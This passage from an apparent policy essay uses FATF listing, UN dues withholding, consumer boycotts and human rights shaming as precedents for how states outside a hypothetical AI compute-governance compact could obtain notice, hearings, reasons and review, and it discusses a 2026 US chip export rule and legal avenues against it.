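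In 2010 the Task Force began publishing lists under a new system with milder language. Most of the countries it names are on what people call the grey list. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) describes them as "actively working with the FATF" to fix weaknesses in their rules. A separate blacklist covers countries that don't cooperate. The Task Force has asked members to take countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

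The grey list publicly names countries with weak rules, but it does not require banks to stop doing business with anyone. Morse explains that banks react to it because their own regulators require extra checks on risky customers without saying exactly who is risky, and fine banks that get this wrong. By her figures, these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. The list gives banks an easy way to decide who is risky. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks leave. The country's own banks, which rarely ask for stricter regulation, then lobby their government for it.

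### Did listed countries change their laws?

In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. By Morse's count, about 20 had a strong law on the subject in 2009, and more than 100 had one by 2015. She found that almost all the countries on the new list adopted a strong law within 60 months, compared with about a quarter of those that stayed off it. The listed countries had started further behind, since none of them had such a law in 2009.

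This comparison can't separate the banks' reaction from everything else that comes with a listing. The Task Force tells a listed country which laws to change, keeps checking on it, and removes it from the list only when it has made enough progress. Some governments might have complied just to end the embarrassment. Morse also found that the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest, which points more directly to banks.

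A government can also pass a law and do little with it. Morse reports that terrorist attacks decline after countries adopt comprehensive laws, but she doesn't claim that the laws caused the decline, because a government may pass one when it is already taking other measures against terrorism. There isn't even good data on how much money laundering takes place.

### Did money stay away?

A country with weak financial rules may lose investors for many reasons, so it is hard to say how much of the loss is due to gray-listing. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated the effect using quarterly data from 2000 to 2017. Their main analysis covered 81 countries, mostly emerging or developing economies, and 28 of the 81 had been on the list. They started with 2,842 possible control variables, including interest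 rates, growth forecasts and credit ratings. They used a statistical technique called lasso to select the variables that best predicted either capital flows or listing, then estimated the effect of listing with those variables held constant.

Capital inflows fell by an estimated 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was listed, with a margin of error from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. The figure compares a quarter's inflows with a quarter's GDP, so it doesn't mean that a country loses 7.6 percent of its annual income. The main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, the fall was 4.8 percent. Listings made up less than one percent of the observations, so a few unusual episodes could have a large influence on the result.

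A newer study from the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026), used related methods and estimated a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. It also tested for a sudden break at the date of publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This second test better isolates the effect of the list itself, but it leaves out anything banks did earlier because they expected a bad evaluation. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss was reversed, possibly because banks find it costly to rebuild relationships they have closed.

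*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) measured bank lending and found that international banks moved resources away from listed states. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramaki, 2016) counted payments using records from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers.

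| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Number of payments, 2004–2014 | 7–10 percent fewer payments received; no consistent change in payments sent |
| Morse | Bank lending into the country, 2010–2015 | A fall of about 15–16 percent |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows, 2000–2017 | A fall of 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows | A fall of 1.3–2.6 percent of quarterly GDP |

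The estimate for bank lending is the least reliable because it rests on only ten listed countries. With all 47 countries listed in those years included, the fall shrinks to about 2 percent and could easily be due to chance. Several older studies of the earlier lists also found little or no effect. Listing probably reduces the money coming into a country, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

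The threat of financial loss may work even where the actual loss is small. A finance minister whose bankers tell her that foreign lenders are about to leave is unlikely to wait for better statistics. This would help explain why nearly every listed country changed its law although the evidence of financial harm is mixed. If so, a listing can put pressure on a government for as long as officials and bankers believe it will do financial harm.

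### Who could do this to whom

The Task Force's members include all the economies most important to international finance, so their banks could do financial harm to Nauru that Nauru could never do to them. The Task Force could hurt only countries that depended on its members' financial system. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

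Some of the harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the rules. Morse describes Caribbean countries that used to have four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. For a time no bank was willing to operate in Vanuatu or Nauru. The list was only one cause. New capital rules and the general expense of screening customers also drove banks away. She doubts the Task Force foresaw any of this in 2010.

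The Task Force has also put pressure on its own members. Greece was on one of the first lists under the new system, and the Task Force threatened to suspend Turkey before Turkey changed its law. Both countries are treaty allies of the United States, as is the Philippines, which was also listed, so the list isn't used only against unfriendly governments. Even so, members that faced no listing had much less reason to hurry. Germany took longer to adopt a comprehensive law than some of the listed countries did. American laws on trusts and real estate have let people hide money in the United States, but few banks could realistically refuse to deal with the United States because of the risk.

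Country C, which is on the example compact's list of non-cooperating states, could end up in a similar position to Nauru. The authority would only have to publish the list if banks or suppliers had their own reasons to act on it.

### What the Task Force changed

Listed countries objected that a small group had judged them by rules it had written for itself. The objection had some effect when the group needed help from institutions that most of those countries belonged to.

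In 2002 the boards of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank agreed on several conditions for adopting the Task Force's recommendations as the standard for their own assessments of countries. One condition, recorded in the IMF and World Bank's *Twelve-Month Pilot Program of Anti-Money Laundering and Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2004), was that the Task Force should not start another round of listing, at least during a twelve-month trial. The Fund's directors wanted the assessments to be "uniform, voluntary, and cooperative", the phrase IMF (2002) uses for the Fund's existing reviews of standards, and blacklisting did not fit that description. The Task Force reviewed no new countries under its first listing programme after 2001.

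The two institutions had bargaining power because they led or shared 33 of the 41 assessments in the trial, work that the Task Force and its regional bodies would have struggled to do alone. Nothing in the record proves that complaints from listed states prompted the boards to act, but those states had directors on the boards to speak for them and had none in the Task Force. The success was temporary, since listing returned in 2010. The IMF responded by letting its staff take part in the new reviews but telling them to stay out of anything coercive.

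A second change came in October 2024, when FATF (2024) announced that it would give priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries, and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It will normally leave out the least developed countries unless it thinks they pose a significant risk, and those it does review may get two years to make progress first. It expects this to halve the number of countries with little administrative capacity on the list in the next cycle.

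The Task Force says the change is meant to relieve poor countries and focus on bigger risks. It doesn't mention complaints, but years of criticism about the harm to small states may well have contributed. Staying off the list probably helps a poor country more than a better hearing before being listed. But the members made this decision too, and a non-member country still has no vote if they reverse it.

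### Withholding money from the United Nations

The United States has tested how far a funder can push an international body. In 1985 it was paying a quarter of the UN's regular budget and had one vote among more than 150 in the General Assembly. Congress passed a law, the Kassebaum amendment, that would cut the US share to a fifth unless the UN gave members votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The Assembly refused to change the voting rule. But in December 1986 it agreed to reduce the UN's staff and to seek consensus on the budget, which gave large contributors something close to a veto.

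The United States kept withholding money, and by 1999 it owed more than a billion dollars by the UN's count. That year Congress offered to pay $926 million in stages if the UN met further conditions, including a lower American share of the budget. In December 2000 the Assembly cut the maximum share for any country from 25 to 22 percent, and other members agreed to pay more. The American businessman Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover part of the gap in the first year.

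So withholding dues worked, at least on the UN's finances and budget procedure, even without an agreed standard. Congress said the UN was wasteful, while many other governments thought the United States was at fault, because the UN Charter obliges members to pay the share that the Assembly sets. Withholding also hurt third parties, because the UN was short of cash and delayed repaying countries, several of them poor, that had sent troops on its peacekeeping missions.

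The UN could respond only with its rule that a member two years behind on its dues can lose its vote in the General Assembly, and in 1999 the United States paid just enough to keep its vote. The poorest members each pay a thousandth of one percent of the budget, so if one of them withheld its dues in protest, it would barely affect the UN's finances but could lose its vote.

### What Nike's customers achieved

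Consumers can sometimes put pressure on a company on behalf of outsiders who can't do so themselves. In the 1990s, activists campaigned against Nike over the pay and conditions of factory workers in countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam. The workers weren't employed by Nike directly and mostly couldn't afford its shoes, but the activists publicised their situation to people who could afford them. In 1998 Nike's head, Phil Knight, admitted that its products had "become synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised higher minimum ages, cleaner air in the factories and outside monitoring.

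A promise of this kind might mean very little, so evidence on wages is useful. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) compared Indonesian factories in the industries and districts that campaigners had targeted with other factories, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages rose considerably more in the targeted factories. Profits fell and smaller plants became more likely to close, but the study found no significant loss of jobs overall. The Indonesian government was also raising the minimum wage in those years, partly under American pressure, and the comparison with other factories was meant to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the minimum wage.

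Nike's own records are less encouraging about working conditions in general. Locke, Qin and Brause (2007), in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, studied audits of more than 800 of the company's suppliers in 51 countries and concluded that monitoring alone had produced only limited results. Wages are easier to check than the treatment of workers on an ordinary day, and a supplier usually knows when an inspector is coming. Pressure from shoppers also weakens as it passes through the brand to a contractor that may make shoes for several brands.

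It isn't clear how many people stopped buying Nike's products. Its sales fell in 1998, but the Asian financial crisis hurt them at the same time. The company may have responded mainly to the risk to its image, which matters more to a sportswear brand than to, say, a cement manufacturer. The workers benefited from the pressure on Nike but didn't control it. If campaigners had moved on to another cause, the workers could not have made customers keep up the pressure.

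### Brent Spar: the right target and the wrong number

The British government allowed Shell to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage installation, in the deep Atlantic. German motorists had no vote in Britain, but many of them bought Shell's petrol. After Greenpeace activists occupied the installation in the spring of 1995, German drivers began to boycott the company, and according to press reports some stations lost as much as half their sales. A few people attacked petrol stations, one with a firebomb. Chancellor Helmut Kohl raised the matter with the British prime minister, John Major. Shell gave up the plan on 20 June, the same day that Major defended it in Parliament.

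Greenpeace's Brent Spar campaign is one of the strongest examples of outsiders restraining a government and a large company. It took weeks and involved no court. Unfortunately, Greenpeace had alleged that there were 5,000 tons of oil, and the true figure turned out to be roughly 100 at most. Shell had long since given in by the time the group apologised in September.

The false figure may not have decided the outcome. Greenpeace published it only a few days before Shell backed down, when the boycott was already under way, and Greenpeace's main argument was that companies shouldn't dump their waste at sea. Governments around the north-east Atlantic largely accepted that argument in 1998, when they banned the dumping of most offshore installations. Shell cut the Brent Spar into sections, which became part of a quay in Norway.

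Still, Shell lost sales before it had a chance to answer the accusation, and an apology doesn't bring them back. The Task Force sends a country its draft report before listing it, but a boycott has no such stage. Pressure that works quickly because nobody has to prove anything will sometimes punish the wrong people. A small company or a poor country would also have found it harder than Shell did to get the figures checked.

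### When governments shame one another

Since 2008, every UN member state has taken its turn to receive recommendations on its human rights record from other members, in a process called the Universal Periodic Review. Terman and Voeten (2018), in *The relational politics of shame*, found that governments go easier on their strategic partners than on other states, even though a state is more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner.

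Politics also affected who faced formal condemnation. Until 2006 the UN had a Commission on Human Rights, whose members voted on resolutions against particular countries. In *The Politics of Shame* (2006), Lebovic and Voeten found that the Commission's choice of targets depended a good deal on alliances and power during the Cold War, and that a country's human rights record counted for more afterwards. This is some evidence that a biased forum can improve, although it took a change in world politics.

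It is harder to establish whether the criticism reduces abuse. *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton 2008) examined 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Governments criticised by the UN, the press or campaign groups often went on to improve some political rights but continued or even increased other abuses, including killings and torture. Some governments may lack control over their police, while others may hold an election to satisfy their critics and then use violence to win it. These patterns don't prove that criticism causes abuse, because a worsening crisis in a country is likely to increase both.

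Defiance can also help a government at home. Gruffydd-Jones (2019), in *Citizens and Condemnation*, found that China's state media sometimes publicise foreign criticism, particularly from a rival such as the United States, since people who see it as an attack on their country may rally to the government. A leader who expects this reaction has no reason to fear condemnation and may even welcome it.

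Criticism usually works better when someone can back it with more than words. Murdie and Davis's *Shaming and Blaming* (2012) found that criticism by human rights organisations was followed by improvement when those organisations also had a strong presence inside the country, or when other governments and organisations joined in. Lebovic and Voeten's *The Cost of Shame* (2009) found that countries condemned by the UN commission later received less money from multilateral lenders, especially the World Bank. Individual donor governments did not cut their aid in the same way. They may have wanted to keep a useful relationship, and perhaps found it easier to let the Bank act than to punish a partner themselves.

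### The conditions that recur

In all these cases, the result depended heavily on whether somebody controlled something the target needed. The Task Force's members controlled access to banks, Congress controlled a quarter of the UN's budget, and shoppers controlled Nike's sales. France, Germany and Russia had no comparable leverage over the United States before the Iraq war. Human rights bodies rarely have such leverage either, which partly explains why their record is uneven even though most governments have signed treaties setting out what they owe their citizens.

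Critics with little power need an agreed standard to appeal to. Nike's critics could appeal to a widespread belief that children shouldn't work in factories, which gave shoppers who had never met the workers a reason to take their side. A powerful funder can do without such a standard, as Congress did when it got much of what it wanted from the UN. Where people disagree about the standard, whoever controls the money or the market tends to choose it.

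Whether the pressure reaches the right target depends on public information. Banks can learn from the Task Force's reports which countries have failed, and governments can learn what they have to fix. Nike's inspectors had more trouble finding out what went on in hundreds of factories, and German drivers were acting on a number that was wrong by a factor of at least fifty. Someone other than the accuser has to be able to check the facts, preferably before the damage is done.

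A country or a group of workers can help to supply the standard and the information, but the leverage usually belongs to someone else, who may lose interest or want something different. German drivers had their own leverage because they were prosperous customers of the company they were angry with. The countries on the Task Force's first list came closest to borrowing leverage when the Fund and the Bank agreed to help only if new listings stopped. Eight years later, the Task Force was publishing lists again.

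## What transparency, participation, reasons and review would mean for states outside an AI regime

No treaty like the example compact exists. Governments have set up several international bodies that deal with AI, but none can license a training run or stop a shipment of chips.

| Body | Who belongs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States | Compares ways of testing advanced models |
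| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, no more than two of any one nationality | Assesses the evidence each year without prescribing policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN member states, and to companies, researchers and campaign groups | Holds discussions, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |

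China, India and Brazil were not among the network's founders, and Kenya was the only African founder. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Countries outside the network learn later than members how to tell whether a model is dangerous, which Country B needs to know. But the network can't give non-members orders or deny them chips.

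The UN bodies are far more open but have no more power. The General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military uses of AI, and neither has any authority over exports. A country that wants advanced chips has to deal with national export agencies, above all the American one.

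### An American rule on chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, put its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) into force on 19 November 2026. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies that can't import advanced chips from using those in other countries remotely. It is probably the closest thing now in operation to the compact's chip ban, although only one government made it.

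Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

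The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so an American firm can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian firm would need. The rule covers Singapore even though it helped to found the network of safety institutes.

The bureau released the text to the public on 16 November, only three days before it took effect. Data centres that already served Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. A longer warning would have let buyers stock up on chips, which is a good reason to rush the rules on new sales. It is a weaker reason to rush details that could have waited, such as how to count the computing power of several linked data centres.

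The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its invitation doesn't restrict who may comment by nationality, so a Brazilian ministry can submit comments through the same website as an American chip company. The rule is "interim final", which means it binds people immediately but the bureau may still revise it.

Even this invitation is more than the law requires. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) section exempts export controls from the usual duty to give notice and take comments. A separate BIS rule that month, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), cited the exemption as the bureau's authority to act "without prior notice and comment". But the same section of the code requires the President to notify two committees of Congress in advance and explain the purpose of any amendment, whereas Malaysia can comment only afterwards,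 and only if the bureau allows it.

The bureau argues that access to this computing power could help hostile governments develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. These are reasons for restricting China. For the five other countries, the rule's summary gives only one reason, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that buyers there may pass the chips on. Brazil could not rebut that without knowing which shipments were diverted or what would count as an improvement.

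The summary also warns of consequences for countries that "tolerate evasion", including import restrictions and a lower status under American export rules. This goes beyond a refusal to sell, because it presses governments to police their own data centres. By Miller's test, this pressure is close to coercion, so those governments have a stronger claim to be heard than they would under a flat ban.

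Under GAL, officials should also respect legitimate expectations. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to export controls. Companies may well have relied on that advice when building data centres. The 90-day period gives them some protection, but Morrison Foerster finds "contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

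### Appealing against a refusal

Someone who is refused a licence can appeal within the bureau. Under the regulations in BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, any person whom a decision directly and adversely affects has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary who heads the bureau. The appellant may request an informal hearing, normally held in Washington, but the Under Secretary can deny the request. The licence refusal usually stays in force during the appeal. The Under Secretary's decision on the appeal must be in writing and give reasons, and it is final.

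A foreign buyer would have to show that a refusal addressed to the seller affected it directly. The procedure also doesn't cover appeals against a regulation. A Brazilian company could perhaps contest one refusal, but Brazil can't use the procedure to contest its place among the five countries.

The Under Secretary is hardly an independent reviewer of the bureau's decisions, and may not control the policy. According to the bureau's press release, BIS (2026), the rule was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council and at their direction, so a government that persuaded the bureau might still have to persuade them.

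American courts offer little more. The exemption that removes notice and comment also removes ordinary judicial review, leaving only a narrow claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The federal appeals court in Washington explained how narrow that claim is in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). The Commerce Department had found that a spinning mill in Xinjiang used forced labour, so it put the mill on its Entity List, whose members generally can't receive American exports. The company denied using forced labour and argued that the statute allowed the department to list threats to security but not abusers of human rights.

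The judges asked whether the department had plainly violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, not whether the company had the better reading of the statute. They quoted an earlier judgment that called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and doubted that it could be used to enforce the department's own regulations. They also deferred to the executive on foreign affairs. They concluded that the department probably hadn't committed such a violation, and refused an injunction.

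Moloney (2025) wants to protect the bureau's authority but criticises its Entity List decisions for a lack of transparency, long delays and limited review. The November rule is easier to read and comment on than many international decisions, but an outsider whose objection goes unanswered has almost no recourse in the United States.

### An understanding without a text

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's November report, no written statement released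 after the talks included that agreement.

These accounts describe different commitments. An officer who approves a target list drawn up by a machine is involved in the decision but may have little control over the machine. Without a text, other governments can't tell which commitment the two leaders made, so they have no agreed standard for judging later conduct.

GAL mostly doesn't cover an informal understanding between two presidents. Kingsbury and colleagues exclude treaty-making from their definition of administration, and an informal understanding gives officials even less to administer than a treaty would. Older rules against secret diplomacy don't cover it either. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, but a political understanding isn't a treaty. Since 2023, US law has also required the State Department to report important non-binding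 instruments to Congress and publish them, but a conversation leaves it little to publish.

That would change if officials turned the understanding into routine work. After an earlier summit in September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States had announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If officials used the channel to decide which accidents other governments should be told about, they would be running a transnational network of the kind GAL covers, and Country B could reasonably ask for their criteria.

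Country B would have had a weak case for a hearing before Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024. A promise by two powerful governments to restrain themselves takes nothing from Country B and probably makes it safer, and observers could easily have spoiled the talks. It has a much better case for seeing the result. After the meeting, the White House published a sentence affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and other governments could quote even that one sentence. The case for a hearing would become much stronger if the two powers agreed to keep advanced systems or chips from everyone else.

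### Taking the chip ban to court

Teter (2026) argues in *Out of Control* that foreign governments lack "a meaningful or effective forum" in which to challenge the broadest American export controls. These controls bar companies anywhere in the world from selling Entity List firms almost anything made with certain American technology, including cars and old laptops. She seems right that no court is likely to stop them. A court might still give Country A a reasoned judgment to use elsewhere.

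Malaysia could start by complaining to the WTO that its buyers need a licence when buyers in some neighbouring countries don't. The WTO's main agreement on goods forbids most restrictions on exports, including those imposed through licences, and requires members to treat one another equally. The United States would reply with the security exception, which allows a member to take action it considers necessary for its essential security in an emergency in international relations and a few other circumstances.

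The United States holds that each government decides for itself whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It ruled that panels may check whether an emergency exists and whether the government is invoking the exception in good faith. Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. In December 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence in disputes over steel and aluminium tariffs and over labels on goods from Hong Kong. They did not think the international tensions in those cases were serious enough to count as an emergency.

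Good faith could be a problem for some American controls. In September 2025 the bureau extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which by Teter's account added tens of thousands of firms. It then suspended the extension as part of a bargain with China, and the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. A government that gives up a security measure in return for economic concessions will have trouble arguing that security required it. This criticism is weaker against the November 2026 rule, because that rule covers only advanced chips and related items, and Teter accepts controls on products with credible security implications.

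Even if Malaysia won, it might gain nothing. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, and the appeal stops the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this after the December 2022 rulings. The winning government then has no prospect of retaliating lawfully, a prospect that probably helped the shrimp exporters obtain a fairer procedure. China began a WTO complaint over American chip controls in December 2022 and has not obtained a ruling.

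Country A might do better to sue a different member of the compact. The European Union, Japan, Brazil, Singapore and other governments have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. If Country A and one of the compact's five members had both joined that agreement, the member couldn't escape a ruling by appealing to a vacant appeals body. But a judgment against Japan, for example, would not oblige the United States to release chips that American companies sell.

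The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, through a general declaration, a treaty or an agreement about the particular case. The United States withdrew its general declaration during the litigation with Nicaragua, and China doesn't have one. An old commercial treaty sometimes gives the court jurisdiction instead. Iran used one in 2018 to challenge renewed American sanctions, and the court ordered the United States to let through medicines, food and parts needed for the safety of civil aircraft while the case continued. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty.

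Country B has the better legal argument before this court because it can rely on the duty of due diligence. It would still need a compact member that had consented to the court's jurisdiction. Britain and Japan have made general declarations of consent, with reservations, so whether Country B can bring a case could depend on which five governments had joined the compact.

An advisory opinion avoids the need for consent. The UN General Assembly can ask the court about any legal question, and each country has one vote there, so five governments can't block a request on their own. Vanuatu led the campaign for the climate opinion, which the Assembly requested in March 2023 and the court delivered in July 2025. That would be a long wait for anyone whose chips were being held at customs. Advisory opinions aren't binding, and the court may decline to give one if doing so would amount to settling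 a dispute without a party's consent, although it rejected that objection in 2019 before advising Britain to end its administration of the Chagos Islands.

The wording of the question would matter a great deal. If the Assembly asked whether states may refuse to sell chips to non-members, the court could repeat its view from the Nicaragua case that a state need not trade unless it has promised to. Country A would be worse off, because the five could cite the opinion against it. A better question for Country B would be what states must do before they license a training run that could endanger other countries. The court could answer that by applying existing law on risk assessment, notification and consultation. The Assembly could also ask whether governments that restrict access to a technology of general importance must first hear the countries affected. That question would suit Country A,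 but the court would have very little law to apply.

### Proposals for a global administrative law of AI

José Ignacio Hernández G., a Venezuelan professor of administrative law, would create the missing law along with a new institution. His article in The Regulatory Review, *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI*, sets out three steps. Scholars and officials would first compare national systems and identify common principles, such as transparency, reason-giving, due process and proportionality. Governments and civil society would then cooperate through non-binding instruments. Finally, governments would create a global agency with the power to make rules and decide cases. He builds on a proposal by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI.

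The principles on his list would help outsiders, but he mainly wants them to make a global agency effective against shared risks, and an agency that included every country would have no outsider states. The example compact differs because it would combine strong powers with few members. Events have also departed from his sequence, because the United States already makes binding rules that restrict buyers around the world, while international cooperation on AI remains at his second step. He acknowledges that global structures still depend on treaties and on the capacity of individual governments, which he thinks is a greater difficulty in the global South.

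A more modest approach would add procedures to whatever regime the powerful governments are willing to create. Countries A, B and C could ask the compact to commit to notice, a hearing before a listing, reasons with the secrets removed, and an independent reviewer with security clearance.

### Notice and a hearing

The authority would give Country A notice by publishing planned changes to the computing threshold, or to the conditions for buying chips, perhaps 60 days ahead. If advance notice would set off a rush to buy, the authority could make the change first and take comments afterwards, as the American bureau did. It should then have to publish a reply to the main comments by a fixed date.

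A state outside the regime needs to know when a member is about to license a training run in which an accident could cause harm in other countries. The International Law Commission's articles on hazardous activities already describe the information the outside state should receive.

The members might agree to give notice because it is a small burden and their own companies also want time to adapt. They would be more reluctant to warn Country B about particular training runs, because a schedule of the most dangerous ones would interest foreign spies and developers treat their plans as trade secrets. The authority could partly meet these objections by describing the type of risk and the precautions without naming the developer.

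Country C should get a hearing before the authority lists it. The authority would send it the draft finding and allow it, say, 30 days to reply and meet the officials, much as the Financial Action Task Force does. Surprise matters less than when governments freeze a suspect's bank account, because a country can't flee. Its companies could stockpile chips, though, so the authority might hold back large shipments until the hearing ended.

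A hearing could save the members from an embarrassing mistake, and Country C might offer to fix the problem without a listing. But the delay would give Country C's friends among the five time to protect it. The American rule avoids this delay. It allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, and the summary of that power doesn't mention consulting the country concerned.

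A private hearing would carry a risk for Country C, because the members might offer to leave it off the list in return for something unrelated to AI, such as a vote at the UN. Publishing the charge and the reply afterwards would make such a deal harder to hide.

### Reasons and review

When a member refuses a chip order from Country A, it should give reasons specific enough for Country A to answer. "Risk of diversion" is too vague. The member could instead say that inspectors couldn't account for 400 chips at a particular data centre, and it needn't reveal how they found out.

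American law has already moved in this direction with a different list, the Defense Department's Section 1260H list of companies that it regards as working with the Chinese military. As the D.C. Circuit (2026) recounts, Congress amended the law in 2024 to require a justification for each company on the unclassified part of the list. The amendments also provide for classified information when a court reviews a listing. If the department can give reasons to companies that it links to the Chinese military, the compact could give reasons to a hospital in Country A.

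Under the American chip rule, a company that wants part of its comment kept confidential must state the legal basis for withholding it and supply a public version. The authority could meet the same requirement when it withholds parts of its own decisions.

Members have some interest in giving specific reasons for their decisions. They need customs officers and chip sellers to apply those decisions, and people are more likely to cooperate when they understand the grounds. But specific reasons can turn out to be wrong, and they may show that a member was protecting its own industry. Intelligence agencies will also worry that several harmless-looking explanations, read together, could reveal how they detect smuggling.

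Somebody then has to check the evidence that the public version leaves out. A reviewer with security clearance could read the whole file, question the officials and report whether the evidence supported the decision. In a case from Country B, the reviewer would check whether the authority had really considered an accident abroad.

The Ombudsperson for the UN terrorism list is the obvious model, but the rule that only a unanimous Security Council can reject a recommendation would work less well in the compact. The Council's fifteen members include rivals and rarely agree unanimously on such matters, whereas the compact's five members are close allies and could agree quickly. The compact would need a higher barrier, perhaps requiring the consent of a state outside the group for any rejection.

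The members could also keep out any reviewer they thought too independent, because they would control security clearance. To limit this, they could clear a dozen candidates and let non-member states choose among them.

The five might accept a reviewer because they don't entirely trust one another. Each may suspect another's export agency of favouring companies from its own country, and complaints from refused buyers would expose this. The five would also find it hard to argue that nobody outside an agency can safely see the evidence, because BIS's regulations already allow officials to show classified material privately to a judge if a court reviews an export decision.

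Review is still the commitment they would probably resist most. Governments often share intelligence on condition that the recipient passes it to nobody else, so one member could keep the reviewer from seeing a file. A critical report would also be harder to dismiss than a complaint from Country A. If the five refused review, they could at least agree that each national agency would offer foreign buyers an internal appeal with written reasons, as the American bureau does in some cases. Country A could then contest those reasons, though it would have to accept the secret evidence without seeing it.

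Some knowledge would be too dangerous to share even in summary. To explain why it refused a training licence, the authority might have to describe how a model could help someone make a pathogen, or how to train an equally capable model with computing power below the threshold. Biologists faced a similar problem in 2011, when an American advisory board recommended that two journals leave out details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials were supposed to pass the details to scientists who needed them, but nobody found a workable way to do it, and in 2012 the board dropped its objection to publishing revised versions in full. If the authority's reasons were too dangerous to summarise, Country A or B might learn only that the reviewer had seen the evidence and found it sufficient. The reviewer should decide when this exception applies, because the authority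 would be tempted to use it whenever its reasons were weak.

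## Which pressures states outside an AI regime could apply

The compact's five governments would have to agree to each of those procedures before an outsider could use it, but some pressures need no such agreement. A foreign fund can refuse to invest in an AI company, and a country that supplies something scarce can ask for something in return. Countries A, B and C would still have to find a pressure that they could apply and that would affect somebody in the compact.

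### Supervision belongs to the members

Hierarchical accountability would operate inside the authority, whose head could dismiss an inspector for overlooking an illegal training run. The five member governments would exercise supervisory accountability, since they could replace the head or cut the authority's powers. Both should work well, because the people in charge would have access to the files and could remove officials. A minister in Country A, outside the regime, could not see the files or vote, so she would need a friendly member to raise her complaint. That member could drop the complaint as soon as it wanted something from the other four.

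### Foreign governments as investors

The five would presumably pay for the authority themselves, so an outsider would have no money to withhold from it. But AI companies already take money from foreign governments. In 2025 the state investment funds of Qatar and Singapore bought shares in Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. MGX, a fund from Abu Dhabi, helped to finance Stargate, a large data-centre programme for OpenAI. Such a fund could refuse to invest again, and it would usually see enough of a company's accounts to know how much its money mattered.

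But foreign funds often get few rights with their shares. In 2024 a company owned by Abu Dhabi paid about $500 million for nonvoting Anthropic shares that had belonged to FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. The American government also screens foreign stakes in companies with sensitive technology and can make an investor give up a board seat or access to technical information.

Investors may have influence without formal rights. In July 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a leaked message that he wanted purely financial investment from Gulf states. He conceded that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give those investors some soft power. Country A might use this influence to ask for a data centre, but Country B would have more trouble using it to ask for slower training, because an investor normally profits when the company grows quickly.

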